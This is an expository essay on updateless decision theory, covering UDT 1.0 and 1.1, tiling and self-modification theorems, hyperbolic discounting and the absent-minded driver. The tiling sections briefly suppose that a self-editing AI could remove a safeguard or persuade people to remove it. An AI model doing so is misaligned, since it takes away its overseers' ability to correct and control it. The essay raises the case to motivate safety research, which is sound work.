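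Suppose the experimenter tells the agent which try it is on. "First try" and "second try" are then different observations, and a UDT 1.0 agent on its second try optimises only its response to "second try". It has to estimate the probability *q* that it pressed red on the first. Suppose also that the agent doesn't treat its present choice as evidence about the earlier one. Pressing red is then worth 5*q* dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *q*), so red is better whenever *q* is above 2/3. At *q* = 0.8, red is worth $4 and green $2.

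If the agent's prior gives red an 80% chance on both tries, it presses red twice, as it expected, and collects $5. It can do even worse if its prior gives red an 80% chance on the first try and a 50% chance on the second. In that case, the agent presses green first, because it thinks its later self isn't likely enough to press red. It then presses red and gets nothing.

Now suppose the experimenter doesn't say which try it is. The two tries look the same to the agent, so when it supposes "on seeing this, I press green", it supposes green on both, which is worth $10. Red on both is worth $5, so UDT 1.0 picks green. UDT 1.1 picks green whether or not the experimenter says which try it is, because it compares "green on both tries" directly with the alternatives.

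| | UDT 1.0, with an 80% prior for red on each try | UDT 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knows which try it is | Red twice, $5 | Green twice, $10 |
| Tries look alike | Green twice, $10 | Green twice, $10 |

Knowing its position costs the UDT 1.0 agent $5. Once it can tell the tries apart, it has to guess what it does on the other try, as if someone else were choosing. It would avoid the loss if it thought its two choices were strongly correlated, since pressing green would then be good evidence of green on the other try, but the rule doesn't require its prior to contain that correlation. A UDT 1.1 agent cannot lose in this way, because it can still follow any policy that was available without the label by prescribing the same action for both labels.

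Sometimes an agent needs a label that distinguishes one time from another, such as the color of the room it is in. Suppose it wakes on two days, in a red room on one and a blue room on the other, and on the second day doesn't remember the first. It wins $100 if it presses button A on one day and button B on the other. If the rooms looked alike, it could do no better than toss a coin and win half the time. Because they look different, UDT 1.1 selects a policy such as "A in the red room, B in the blue room", which always wins. The opposite assignment is equally good, but the agent does the same calculation on both days, so any fixed tie-breaking rule, such as alphabetical order, gives it the same policy each time. A UDT 1.0 agent whose prior treats the buttons alike finds A and B equally good in either room. If it breaks ties alphabetically, it presses A on both days and wins nothing.

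The problem can arise without clocks or amnesia. The LessWrong wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) gives a version with one choice and a coin. The agent sees how the coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets the money only if a simulation of it that sees the other side of the coin makes the same choice. A UDT 1.0 agent takes the $10 if it thinks the simulation will take $10 with a probability above 2/3, the same threshold as before, while a UDT 1.1 agent takes the $20.

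### One action or a whole policy, with updating

Updateful agents also have to decide whether to consider one action at a time or a whole plan. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) study agents that alternate between acting and observing for a fixed number of steps. They find two natural ways to extend EDT to such agents. At each step, an *action-evidential* agent predicts its next observation from its history and the action it is about to take. A *policy-evidential* agent predicts that observation from its history and everything it would do from then on, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.

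The two kinds of evidential agent can disagree about seeing a doctor. In Everitt and colleagues' example, an agent has a 50% chance of carrying a parasite that makes its host fond of cats. The doctor's cure lowers utility by 4, and an untreated infection lowers it by 10. An agent that skips the doctor may meet a kitten, and petting it adds 1. Healthy agents always meet a kitten and pet it 20% of the time. Infected agents meet one 20% of the time and pet it in 80% of those meetings. Neither kind of agent would pet a kitten, since doing so would be evidence of infection.

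The action-evidential agent sees the doctor, because doing so has an expected utility of −4, while skipping the doctor has one of about −4.3. The policy-evidential agent takes into account from the start that it would refuse a kitten. It counts this as evidence that it is healthy, so it values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and stays at home. By causal standards this is a mistake, because refusing a kitten has no effect on the agent's health.

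The −3.5 depends on how the model treats infected agents that meet no kitten. Everitt and colleagues condition on the histories in which the agent never departs from its policy, and these infected agents still make an idle second choice, which has a 50% chance of matching the policy. Without that choice, skipping the doctor is worth −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent goes to the doctor. If the agent instead conditions on being someone who would refuse a kitten, whether or not it meets one, skipping the doctor is worth −2. This reading is closest to UDT 1.1, whose condition π∗ = π covers entries of the policy that the agent never uses. A UDT 1.1 agent would therefore make the same mistake if its prior linked its policy to the parasite in this way.

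CDT has only one sequential version. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole future policy gives the same prediction for the next observation as intervening on the next action. A causal agent treats its own actions as interventions, so planning a later action gives it no evidence about anything earlier.

The policy-evidential agent considers whole policies, but it isn't updateless. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. With a 99% accurate predictor, the plan "look, then take one box" is worth $990,000 at the start. But once the agent has seen the million, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. It would then abandon the plan, and Everitt and colleagues allow only plans the agent would carry out. Both kinds of evidential agent therefore refuse to look, and take one box without knowing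 what is in it. A UDT 1.1 agent has no reason to avoid looking, since it would take one box either way.

| | Updates on what it has seen | Judges by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on one action | Action-evidential theory | UDT 1.0 |
| Conditions on a whole policy | Policy-evidential theory | UDT 1.1 |

Extra information can hurt agents in three of these four cells. The two evidential agents avoid looking because it would change their standpoint. The UDT 1.0 agent keeps its standpoint fixed, but it can still lose at the buttons because it chooses one entry of its policy at a time.

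### Does acting require the thought "it is now noon"?

Some philosophers would object that a policy chosen in advance leaves something out. John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper and straightened his own sack. He argued that his new belief contained an *essential indexical*, a word such as "I" or "now" whose reference depends on who is thinking it and when, and that no name or description could replace it. If he had forgotten that he was John Perry, he might have learned that John Perry was making the mess and still have walked on.

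In *Now* (2012), Ismail discusses someone who believes they should leave the building whenever the fire alarm sounds. Believing at 12:00 that the alarm sounds at 12:00 won't make them leave unless they also believe it is now 12:00.

David Lewis argued in 1979 that someone could know everything about what the world is like and still not know who they are or what time it is. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is. For Lewis, believing something means ascribing a property to oneself, so believing that it is noon means ascribing to oneself the property of being at noon.

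Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever rejected this tradition in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013). They argued that Perry's shopper is like anyone who fails to realise that two names belong to one person, as Lois Lane does with Superman and Clark Kent, so the case reveals nothing special about "I". They also argued that an explanation of an action can be impersonal. If François believes that François is about to be shot and that ducking would save François, those beliefs can explain why he ducks. He needs no further thought about himself, because ducking is something he can do, whereas he may not be able to shield somebody across the room.

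Ismail takes a middle position. He agrees with Perry that indexicality is essential to rational action, but he puts it in the process of reasoning instead of in the beliefs. In his design for an artificial agent, the beliefs are sentences about dated facts, with no word for "now". A separate variable, at the level of perception and movement, holds the name of the current time. The agent also has directives such as "whenever the alarm sounds, leave", which it follows when it believes that the alarm sounds at the time named by the variable. As time passes, the variable changes without any change to the beliefs.

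Ismail contrasts this with earlier designs that put a term for "now" among the agent's beliefs. Such an agent has to revise its beliefs every time the clock advances. Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque proposed reducing this work by having the agent update only one sentence, which equates "now" with some named time. Ismail objects that an agent that keeps erasing such sentences would not remember having believed them, and people don't seem to forget so selectively.

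A policy has much the same form as Ismail's directives. The entry "on reading 12:00, go to the meeting" contains no "now", and an agent can compare it with other entries without believing anything about the present time. The agent's position matters when it comes to which entry it uses. Perry could reply that the agent must still take the reading in front of it as the reading for its *present* moment, and Ismail would agree that something in the agent has to do this. But this is done once the agent's current input selects an entry, so even if Perry is right about action, it doesn't follow that an agent must judge its policies from the present.

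The dispute matters more when no input distinguishes the agent's moments, because the policy then can't have a separate entry for the first try. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) recommends that someone who wakes without knowing the day act "as if there were no fact of the matter" about which day it is until they find out.

### Whose present counts?

An agent's preferences can also depend on what time it is. Strotz's consumers abandoned their savings plans without having learned anything new. *Updateless Decision Theory* uses the example of hyperbolic discounters, who value a reward in inverse proportion to how long they have to wait for it. To them, $100 in one week is worth as much as $200 in two weeks. People who set an early alarm and then keep pressing snooze may be discounting this way.

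Suppose a hyperbolic discounter can have either $100 in week 10 or $150 in week 11. In week 0, she values the first at 100/10 = 10 and the second at 150/11 = 13.6, so she plans to wait for the $150. In week 9, she values them at 100/1 = 100 and 150/2 = 75, so she takes the $100.

Fixing her prior doesn't resolve this, because the conflict comes from her utilities, and both UDT rules contain a utility *u* as well as a prior *p*. Under UDT 1.1, she waits for the $150 if she uses her week-0 utilities and takes the $100 if she uses her week-9 utilities. If she instead keeps her prior fixed but uses whatever utilities she has at the time, she plans to wait and then takes the $100.

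Dai's original version of UDT forces her to choose, because it assigns utility to complete histories, which don't mark any date as the present. She can't express a preference for rewards that come soon after *now*, only for rewards soon after a particular date, such as 1 January, and the theory doesn't specify which date.

Exponential discounting avoids the reversal. If she multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each week of waiting, $150 is always worth 1.35 times as much to her as $100 a week earlier, so her ranking never changes. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead is also inconsistent over time, because rewards it used to ignore keep coming within its horizon. An agent that always plans up to the same final step doesn't have this problem.

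Another option is to count the agent's valuations at every time, not just the current one. Demski and colleagues suggest that one can think of UDT as utilitarianism applied to one's possible selves, with the agent paying in counterfactual mugging for the sake of the self that sees tails. The hyperbolic discounter could similarly add up the valuations of her selves at different times. From week 0 to week 9, the total is 293 for the $100 and 303 for the $150, so she should wait. Eight of the ten selves prefer to wait and one is indifferent. Only the self in week 9 wants the $100, but that self's valuations are large enough to make the totals close. If she starts counting in week 3 instead, the total is 259 for the $100 and 258 for the $150, so she should take the $100.

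## Would an updateless agent ever want to replace its own procedure?

The hyperbolic discounter and the updating traveller in the desert would both like to bind their later selves, and they could do it without outside help if they could rewrite their own minds. An updateless agent seems to have no reason to rewrite itself, because it already does what it would have committed to do. But *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* points out that without a theorem showing this, nobody could be sure that an agent using UDT would choose to keep it.

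In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy, never has a positive reason to rewrite itself if its environment is fair. The same result for UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time, requires stronger assumptions.

### Trust between moments

Demski and colleagues divide an agent into *agent-moments*, meaning the agent at a single decision. One moment *trusts* another if it would not prefer to modify it when given the chance. Trust depends on which modifications are available. For example, a smoker might trust tomorrow's self with everything except cigarettes. A set of properties *tiles* if earlier moments trust later ones with respect to modifications that could remove those properties. The name compares an agent that stays the same over time to a tile pattern repeated across a floor.

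A property rarely tiles by itself. If an agent is honest only because it values its reputation, it will stay honest only as long as it values its reputation. Demski and colleagues therefore ask whether a whole design tiles.

Researchers ask this question mainly because of AI safety. An AI system that can edit its own code might remove a safeguard, or persuade people to remove it, so its designers need to know that it won't have a motive to do so. The page *Abram Demski* from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes an agent's trust in itself as the simpler case to study before asking when people can justifiably trust an AI system.

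Tiling is also a test of decision theories, since a theory that recommends switching to another theory is in a sense inconsistent. CDT fails this test because a CDT agent that expects a predictor to examine it tomorrow would rewrite itself today to take one box. Letting the agent rewrite itself is not enough to repair CDT. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a blackmailer who predicts an agent's behaviour from its *original* source code. A CDT agent sees that rewriting itself now would not affect the original code, so it makes no change and remains open to blackmail.

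In *Coherent Care*, Demski gives a more general reason to expect an agent to trust its past and future selves. The parts of an animal serve shared purposes, as when a shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and Demski thinks an agent's decisions should likewise not work against each other. This challenges time-slice rationality, which treats an agent on Monday and the same agent on Tuesday as separate decision-makers. It doesn't settle the dispute over updating, because Demski allows that an agent might refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging on the grounds that its purpose is to do well in the real world, whichever world that turns out to be.

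### Why agents that rely on proof have trouble trusting themselves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff began the study of tiling in 2013 with agents that act only on what they can prove. Before such an agent hands control to a successor that reasons the same way, it needs to know that whatever the successor proves will be true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes this difficult. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. An agent that trusted its own proofs about everything could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods.

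*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why self-modification makes the problem worse. The agent has to vouch for every judgement its modified self might make, when it can't even vouch for its present reasoning. One way to avoid this is to let the modified self prove theorems but not act on them, which amounts to restricting which parts of its code the agent may rewrite.

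Trusting one's later self without any reason causes a different problem, which Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. The agent puts a task off forever because at every moment it expects to do it later. They add that the successful results at the time covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any outcome above a threshold.

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues took this as a sign that expected-utility maximisers might tile more easily.

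### Policies that edit themselves

In one model of self-modification, a policy is a list of entries, called *policy-points*, that each pair an observation with an action. A *self-modifying action* forces certain other entries to take particular values. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't constrain the other entries. For example, if a robot can alter its circuits with a soldering iron, the counterpart is pretending to solder.

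A policy's *effective policy* is the policy that results from applying the effects of every self-modification and replacing each self-modifying action with pretending to do it. Suppose the traveller can rewire himself in the desert so that he will pay in the city. His policy might be "in the desert, rewire; in the city, refuse". The rewiring overrides the instruction to refuse, so his effective policy is "in the desert, pretend to rewire; in the city, pay".

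This notation doesn't mark the desert as earlier than the city. Demski and colleagues deliberately leave out an explicit notion of time or causality to stay close to the spirit of UDT. But they still need some order, because if two actions could each overwrite the other, the effective policy might depend on which took effect first. So they require each decision problem to exclude both such conflicts and endless loops of modification. This brings back some notion of time, as they acknowledge, because an agent then can't rewrite what it did yesterday.

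*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) handles time explicitly. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and the policy the agent will use at the next step. To leave itself unchanged, the agent chooses its current policy again. The paper proves that it is possible to build an agent that is free to make any modification but makes none.

Leaving out time is natural for UDT because the agent uses the same prior and utilities at every moment. A later moment is just another case for which the policy specifies an action. The updating traveller wants to commit himself in advance because he will have updated his probabilities by the time he reaches the city. The theorems don't cover the hyperbolic discounter, even if her prior is fixed, because her utilities change.

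### UDT 1.1 has nothing to gain

Any proof that an agent will not modify itself has to assume that the agent isn't punished for staying the same. Demski and colleagues call such conditions *fairness assumptions*. It is fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it could have walked another way, but not for being written in one programming language instead of another. Their first assumption, *Policy Fairness*, is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

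The proof for UDT 1.1 is then very short. Take any self-modifying policy π and write eff(π) for its effective policy. Since eff(π) contains no self-modifications, it is its own effective policy, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). This means that π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness

Eₚ(u | π∗ = π) = Eₚ(u | π∗ = eff(π)).

Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative that modifies nothing, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. For the traveller, rewiring himself and already being someone who pays are both worth −$10,990. The theorem allows ties, so a designer would want the agent to break them in favour of not modifying itself.

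An updateless agent can have reason to replace its own procedure when the fairness assumption fails. Suppose the driver is a poor judge of character but can recognise the rewiring, and picks up only travellers who have had it done. Then an updateless traveller should have it done too. An agent could also have reason to rewrite itself if replacing a long calculation with a fixed answer would save effort, even though its outward behaviour stayed the same.

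The theorem gives a reason to expect an updateless agent to keep its decision procedure, but the agent's safety still depends on its prior and utilities. In the model, a modification can only force an action that was already available to the agent, so if a lock prevents a machine from opening a valve, the theorem doesn't show that the machine will leave the lock alone. If there is no lock and opening the valve is the best policy by the machine's prior and utilities, the machine will open it without needing to rewrite itself.

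Demski and colleagues have a different complaint, that the theorem involves hardly any trust. UDT 1.1 settles every entry in one maximisation, so the earlier self doesn't have to rely on any decision by a later self. Even if the agent repeats the calculation at each decision, it does no significant reasoning about its other selves.

They want a tiling theorem that respects what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the *Vingean principle*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The theorem should allow for an earlier agent that can't predict exactly what the later one will do, but trusts it because of more general facts about how it decides. Programmers are in this position when they expect their chess engine to beat them but don't know what moves it will make. UDT 1.0 is a better candidate for such a theorem because it chooses each action while uncertain about the others.

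### When UDT 1.0 would rewrite itself

UDT 1.0 sometimes has a reason to rewrite itself. In the button problem, an agent that expects to press red on its second try also presses red on its first, although pressing green twice would pay more. If the agent can also press green and rewire itself to press green again, that option earns the full $10, so UDT 1.0 strictly prefers it.

Demski and colleagues' second theorem excludes such cases by adding an assumption, *Policy Coordination*. It requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each action in it also looks at least as good as the action the agent actually takes. The button problem violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but pressing green looks worse than pressing red on either try.

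With this assumption, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose that on some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one, and takes it. By Policy Fairness, the agent's effective policy is just as good as its actual policy. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's action for that observation must then look at least as good as the self-modifying one. But the effective policy contains only ordinary actions, so the agent cannot have strictly preferred the self-modifying one.

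This comes close to assuming the conclusion. Demski and colleagues call Policy Coordination "bold and unjustifiable" because the agent trusts itself only if the theorem assumes that it regards its own decisions as good. The failure also occurs outside the button puzzle. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* treats an agent's moments as players in a game and gives an example in which they keep punishing one another in a stable pattern. Pressing red twice is stable in a similar way, since neither moment can do better by changing its choice alone.

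### The third theorem

The third theorem has the agent reason about how it makes decisions. It relies on five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modifying action changes exactly one entry, which belongs to a different observation, and the action it forces there is an ordinary one.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: a self-modifying action is worth the same as its harmless twin would be if the policy already contained the forced entry.
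- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: consider the best pair of actions for two observations. If the agent supposes only that its second choice will be "whichever action belongs to the best pair", it expects to do at least as well as the best pair would do.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the action that looks best for the second observation by itself is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
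- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it chooses by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it need not know which actions the rule will select.

For example, suppose a delivery drone decides in the evening whether to charge its battery fully or partly, and at dawn whether to fly along the coast or over the mountains. Its prior gives the following expected earnings.

| | Coast | Mountains |
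|---|---|---|
| Full charge | $10 | $4 |
| Part charge | $7 | $1 |

In the evening, the drone could also charge partly and rewire itself to fly over the mountains at dawn. Let *m* be this action, *m̂* charging partly without the rewiring, and *c* flying over the mountains, which the rewiring forces. E(x) is the expected utility of doing *x* in the evening, and E(x, y) is that of doing *x* in the evening and *y* at dawn. In the table below, *x* ranges over ordinary evening actions and *y* over dawn actions. *J* stands for "whichever dawn action belongs to the best pair", and *S* for "whichever dawn action looks best by itself".

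| Step | Drone | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| E(m) = E(m̂, c) | $1 | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| ≤ maxₓ E(x, c) | $4 | The drone could charge fully instead |
| ≤ max over y of maxₓ E(x, y) | $10 | It could also fly by the coast |
| ≤ maxₓ E(x, J) | $10 | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| = maxₓ E(x, S) | $10 | Action Coordination |
| = maxₓ E(x) | $10 | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

The first three lines compare particular actions. In the fourth, the drone describes its dawn action instead of naming it. The fifth line replaces that description with the one UDT 1.0 uses, the action that looks best by itself. The drone already knows that it will choose this way, so the last line drops that supposition without changing the value. The result is the value of the best ordinary action, which is at least as high as the value of *m*. The same argument works for any self-modifying action that the assumptions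 allow.

Here the earlier self does rely on the later one. The drone can leave the dawn decision to its later self because it knows how it will decide. But Action Coordination still excludes the button problem, where red looks best for the second try considered alone, but green is part of the best pair of choices. An alternative proof in the paper's appendix makes a stronger assumption, that the agent expects that learning one of its choices would never change the best action elsewhere. This would exclude someone whose best destination depends on whether they have packed skis or a swimsuit.

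### Knowing how good an unknown choice will be

Faith in Joint Argmax is the assumption that most weakens the third theorem. Suppose the drone is certain that it will follow the UDT 1.0 rule at dawn, but thinks there is only a 70% chance that the calculation will favour the coast. A drone with limited computing power could be in this position, but an ideal reasoner could not, because it would know its own estimates and could see which was higher. Charging fully and leaving the route open is then worth 0.7 × $10 + 0.3 × $4 = $8.20. Charging fully and rewiring itself to fly by the coast is worth $10, so the drone wants to rewire itself.

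The theorem rules this out by requiring the drone to expect the full $10 from a choice it has not yet identified. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that this requirement almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent also needs probabilities about its own probabilities, and the known framework for handling these without contradiction takes too much computation to use.

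In *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, Ed, a mathematics PhD student who works on AI alignment, relaxes the assumption. If the agent's faith in its later choice falls short by at most ε, it prefers a self-modifying action by at most ε. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the error doesn't grow. For the drone, the shortfall and the preference for rewiring are both $1.80.

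Ed then derives conditions under which an agent that faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from the results has an average preference for modifying itself that shrinks to zero. One version makes assumptions about how the agent's choices and payoffs are related. Another has the agent keep trying every combination of ordinary actions forever, but less and less often. The agent can learn the value of a self-modification without carrying it out, by trying the pair of ordinary actions that would have the same effect.

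This makes the theorem more realistic for a drone that flies every day. It is less reassuring about safeguards, because an average can shrink to zero while the agent still strongly prefers to modify itself on rare occasions, and one modification may be enough to remove a safeguard permanently. Trying every combination of actions is also a bad idea if one of them would be catastrophic.

Demski's sequel, *Communication & Trust* (2025), models self-modification differently. The first paper treats self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are certain. As *Understanding Trust project update* explains, the sequel gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is more realistic, since a real robot might damage its processor by picking up something heavy. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) trace the paper to Scott Garrabrant's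 suggestion that UDT agents might do better if they could communicate. In the button problem, for example, if the agent could leave itself a reliable note saying "I pressed green", pressing green would be the only way for the reader of that note to win anything.

The limit of one changed entry per modification leaves a large gap, because replacing a decision procedure usually changes many entries at once. If the traveller switched from UDT to CDT, he would refuse to pay the driver and would also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. The third theorem shows that UDT 1.0 has a reason not to overwrite single answers, but not that it would refuse to replace the whole procedure. Demski and colleagues expect that the one-entry limit can be relaxed considerably, though probably not removed for agents that have to learn from experience. At any finite time, some consequences of a permanent change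 are still to come, so an agent can't wait to see them all before judging whether the change was a good idea.

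## What should an agent do when it cannot tell which stage it has reached?

The man with the fever has to follow the same instruction at both wakings because he cannot tell them apart. Game theorists say that a decision problem has *imperfect recall* if the agent forgets something it earlier knew or did. They call the agent *absentminded* if it can also face the same choice twice in one course of events without realising it. The standard example, from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), is a driver who seems to have a reason to abandon his plan even though nothing unexpected has happened and he still wants what he wanted before.

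### The absent-minded driver

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. He has to leave the motorway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he will have to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

If he can only choose between always exiting and always continuing, he should always continue, and he will end up at the motel. He does better if he can leave each turn to chance. Let *p* be the probability that he continues at a junction. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), and he reaches the motel with probability *p*². The plan is therefore worth

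4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope of this curve, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the plan is worth 4/3. He could carry out this plan by rolling a die at each junction and exiting on a five or a six.

The driver has to roll at each junction he reaches, because a single roll in the bar that settled both turns would only choose between a plan worth 0 and a plan worth 1. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising at the moment of choice can beat every deterministic plan only if the agent is absentminded, a result they trace to John Isbell in 1957. Without absentmindedness, an agent meets each choice at most once, so its expected payoff is a straight-line function of the probability it uses there, and no probability in between can beat both 0 and 1. The driver's payoff contains *p*² because he may meet the same choice twice.

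An updateless agent needs only this calculation to choose. Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* gives the agent a random string at each junction and has it exit on a third of the possible strings. UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 agree if the agent chooses among probabilities of continuing, because both junctions give it the same observation. Neither rule uses a probability that the current junction is the first. One commenter on the post found this unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe, though it gives the right action.

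### Second thoughts at the junction

Suppose the driver has no die and has planned to continue every time. When he reaches a junction, he reconsiders. On this plan he passes both junctions on every trip, so he gives each a probability of one half of being the one he is at. Exiting now would be worth 2 on average and continuing only 1, so he wants to exit. But if he exits whenever he reaches a junction, he would have exited at the first one, so this must be the first and he should continue, which returns him to his original plan and the same argument for exiting.

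A die doesn't remove the conflict. Let *a* be his credence that he is at the first junction, and suppose he reconsiders the whole plan. If he is at the first junction, continuing with probability *p* from here on is worth 4*p* − 3*p*². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. The plan now seems to be worth

*a*(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − *a*)(4 − 3*p*),

which is highest at *p* = (7*a* − 3)/(6*a*), or at zero if that number is negative. This equals 2/3 only if he is certain that he is at the first junction. But a driver who continues two times out of three passes the second junction twice for every three times he passes the first, so *a* should be 3/5. The formula then gives 1/3. He wants to exit twice as often as he planned, because the new plan seems to be worth 9/5 and the old one 8/5.

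He also values the *old* plan more highly than he did in the bar, where it was worth 4/3. In nine trips, he exits at the first junction on three, gets home on two and reaches the motel on four, on average, for a total of 12, or 4/3 per trip. These trips include fifteen moments at a junction. If he wrote down the trip's payoff at each of these moments, he would write "4" four times, "1" eight times and "0" three times. The average is 24/15, or 8/5, which is higher because every trip that passes the first exit appears twice in his notes. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein report an odd consequence that Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed. In the bar, the driver would accept 4/3 in exchange for giving up the trip, but at the first junction he would refuse it, although he always knew he would get that far.

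The reply also describes a test that resembles the self-modification problems of *Understanding Trust*. At each junction, a program works out the driver's plan, and the driver can either carry it out or replace the program with one that always continues with some other fixed probability. If that probability is 1/3, a driver who reasons as above will accept the replacement. But he will accept it at the first junction of every trip, so he will continue with probability 1/3 throughout, which lowers his expected payoff before the trip from 4/3 to 1. An updateless driver keeps the original program. The only plan that a re-optimising driver would never want to replace is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 before the trip.

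### Deciding only the present turn

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) agree that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and at a junction, but deny that there is any paradox. They think he goes wrong by treating his present choice as if it also settled what he does at the other junction, when he can only decide the turn in front of him.

Let *q* be the probability with which he continues at the other junction. By the frequency argument, his credence that he is at the first junction is *a* = 1/(1 + *q*). If he is at the first junction and continues, he will reach the second, where his expected payoff is 4(1 − *q*) + *q* = 4 − 3*q*. If he is at the second and continues, he gets 1. So

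- continuing now is worth *a*(4 − 3*q*) + (1 − *a*) × 1
- exiting now is worth *a* × 0 + (1 − *a*) × 4.

Continuing is better than exiting by (4 − 6*q*)/(1 + *q*), so he should always continue if *q* is below 2/3 and always exit if it is above 2/3. But he knows that he would reason the same way at the other junction, so *q* would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, which contradicts the value he started with. The only consistent value is *q* = 2/3, at which he is indifferent between continuing and exiting.

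| | At the first junction (probability 3/5) | At the second junction (probability 2/5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit now | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue now | 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

He therefore has no reason to depart from the plan he made in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein had already set out this reasoning in their original paper as the *modified multi-self* approach, which treats the driver at each junction as a separate self that takes the other's behaviour as given. They prove that in any decision problem with imperfect recall, a plan that is best in advance gives no self a reason to depart from it.

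The proof relies on the frequency rule for *a*, but the calculation in the bar needs no such rule. A rival rule from the debate over the Sleeping Beauty problem gives the first junction a probability of 2/3. If the driver used that rule, continuing would be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he would no longer be indifferent.

### What remains in dispute

Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, objects that indifference gives the driver no reason to pick 2/3. If the driver is sure that he would continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction, every probability is equally good at this one. But he would be just as indifferent at the other junction, so he would have no grounds for being sure what he would do there. An updateless driver doesn't have this difficulty, because he uses 2/3 as the best plan by his prior. His indifference only shows that he loses nothing by keeping to that plan.

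The driver without a die is a harder case for Aumann and colleagues because neither of his plans is stable. Whether he plans to always continue or always exit, he would gain by doing the opposite now. Aumann and colleagues thought this version uninteresting. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that a theory of rational choice should work for whatever options the agent has, and a driver may not have a die. Always continuing is still the better plan when judged in advance, so an updateless driver does that.

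In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, the economist Itzhak Gilboa argues that a decision problem should never allow an agent to meet the same choice point twice. He replaces the driver with two agents who have the same interests. Chance decides which of them acts first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. In the equilibrium where both follow the same rule, each continues with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. They get home whenever the one who continues acts first, so their expected payoff is 2, which is more than the driver could get from any plan. Piccione and Rubinstein take this as a sign that Gilboa has changed the problem. A driver who can't tell the junctions apart can't arrange to act differently at each one, as two people could.

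Halpern reaches 2/3 by assuming that the driver reconsiders his plan only at the first junction. The plan has the same value there as it had in the bar, so he has no reason to change it. One could defend the assumption by saying that a driver who wanted to change his plan would have done so at the first chance. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why, in that case, he shouldn't also draw conclusions from finding that he *doesn't* want to change it.

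Pierpaolo Battigalli's proposal is easier to see in a case of ordinary forgetting. Suppose one of two bridges is open, with equal probability, and a hiker learns which one at noon but forgets by evening. At noon she can stop at an inn, worth 2, or walk on and pick a bridge in the evening. Crossing the left bridge is worth 3, crossing the right bridge is worth 4, and picking a closed bridge is worth nothing. Her best plan is to stop if the left bridge is open, and otherwise to walk on and turn right, which is worth 3 on average. But when she learns that the left bridge is open, she would rather walk on and turn left.

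Battigalli denies that the hiker can revise her plan in this way. An agent can change its current action, but not its action in a later situation that the original plan might also have led to, because its later self would not notice the change. If the hiker were still walking in the evening, she would take that as a sign that the right bridge was open. Piccione and Rubinstein answer that people sometimes forget what they saw but remember what they resolved to do. For example, an officer may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but able to signal whether to fire. However, if the hiker can remember a resolution, that memory is a policy input, and her best plan from the start would have been to resolve at noon to cross whichever bridge was open. That plan is worth 3.5, and she has no reason to abandon it. The conflict arises only if she assumes at noon that she will remember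 more than she assumed when she made the plan.

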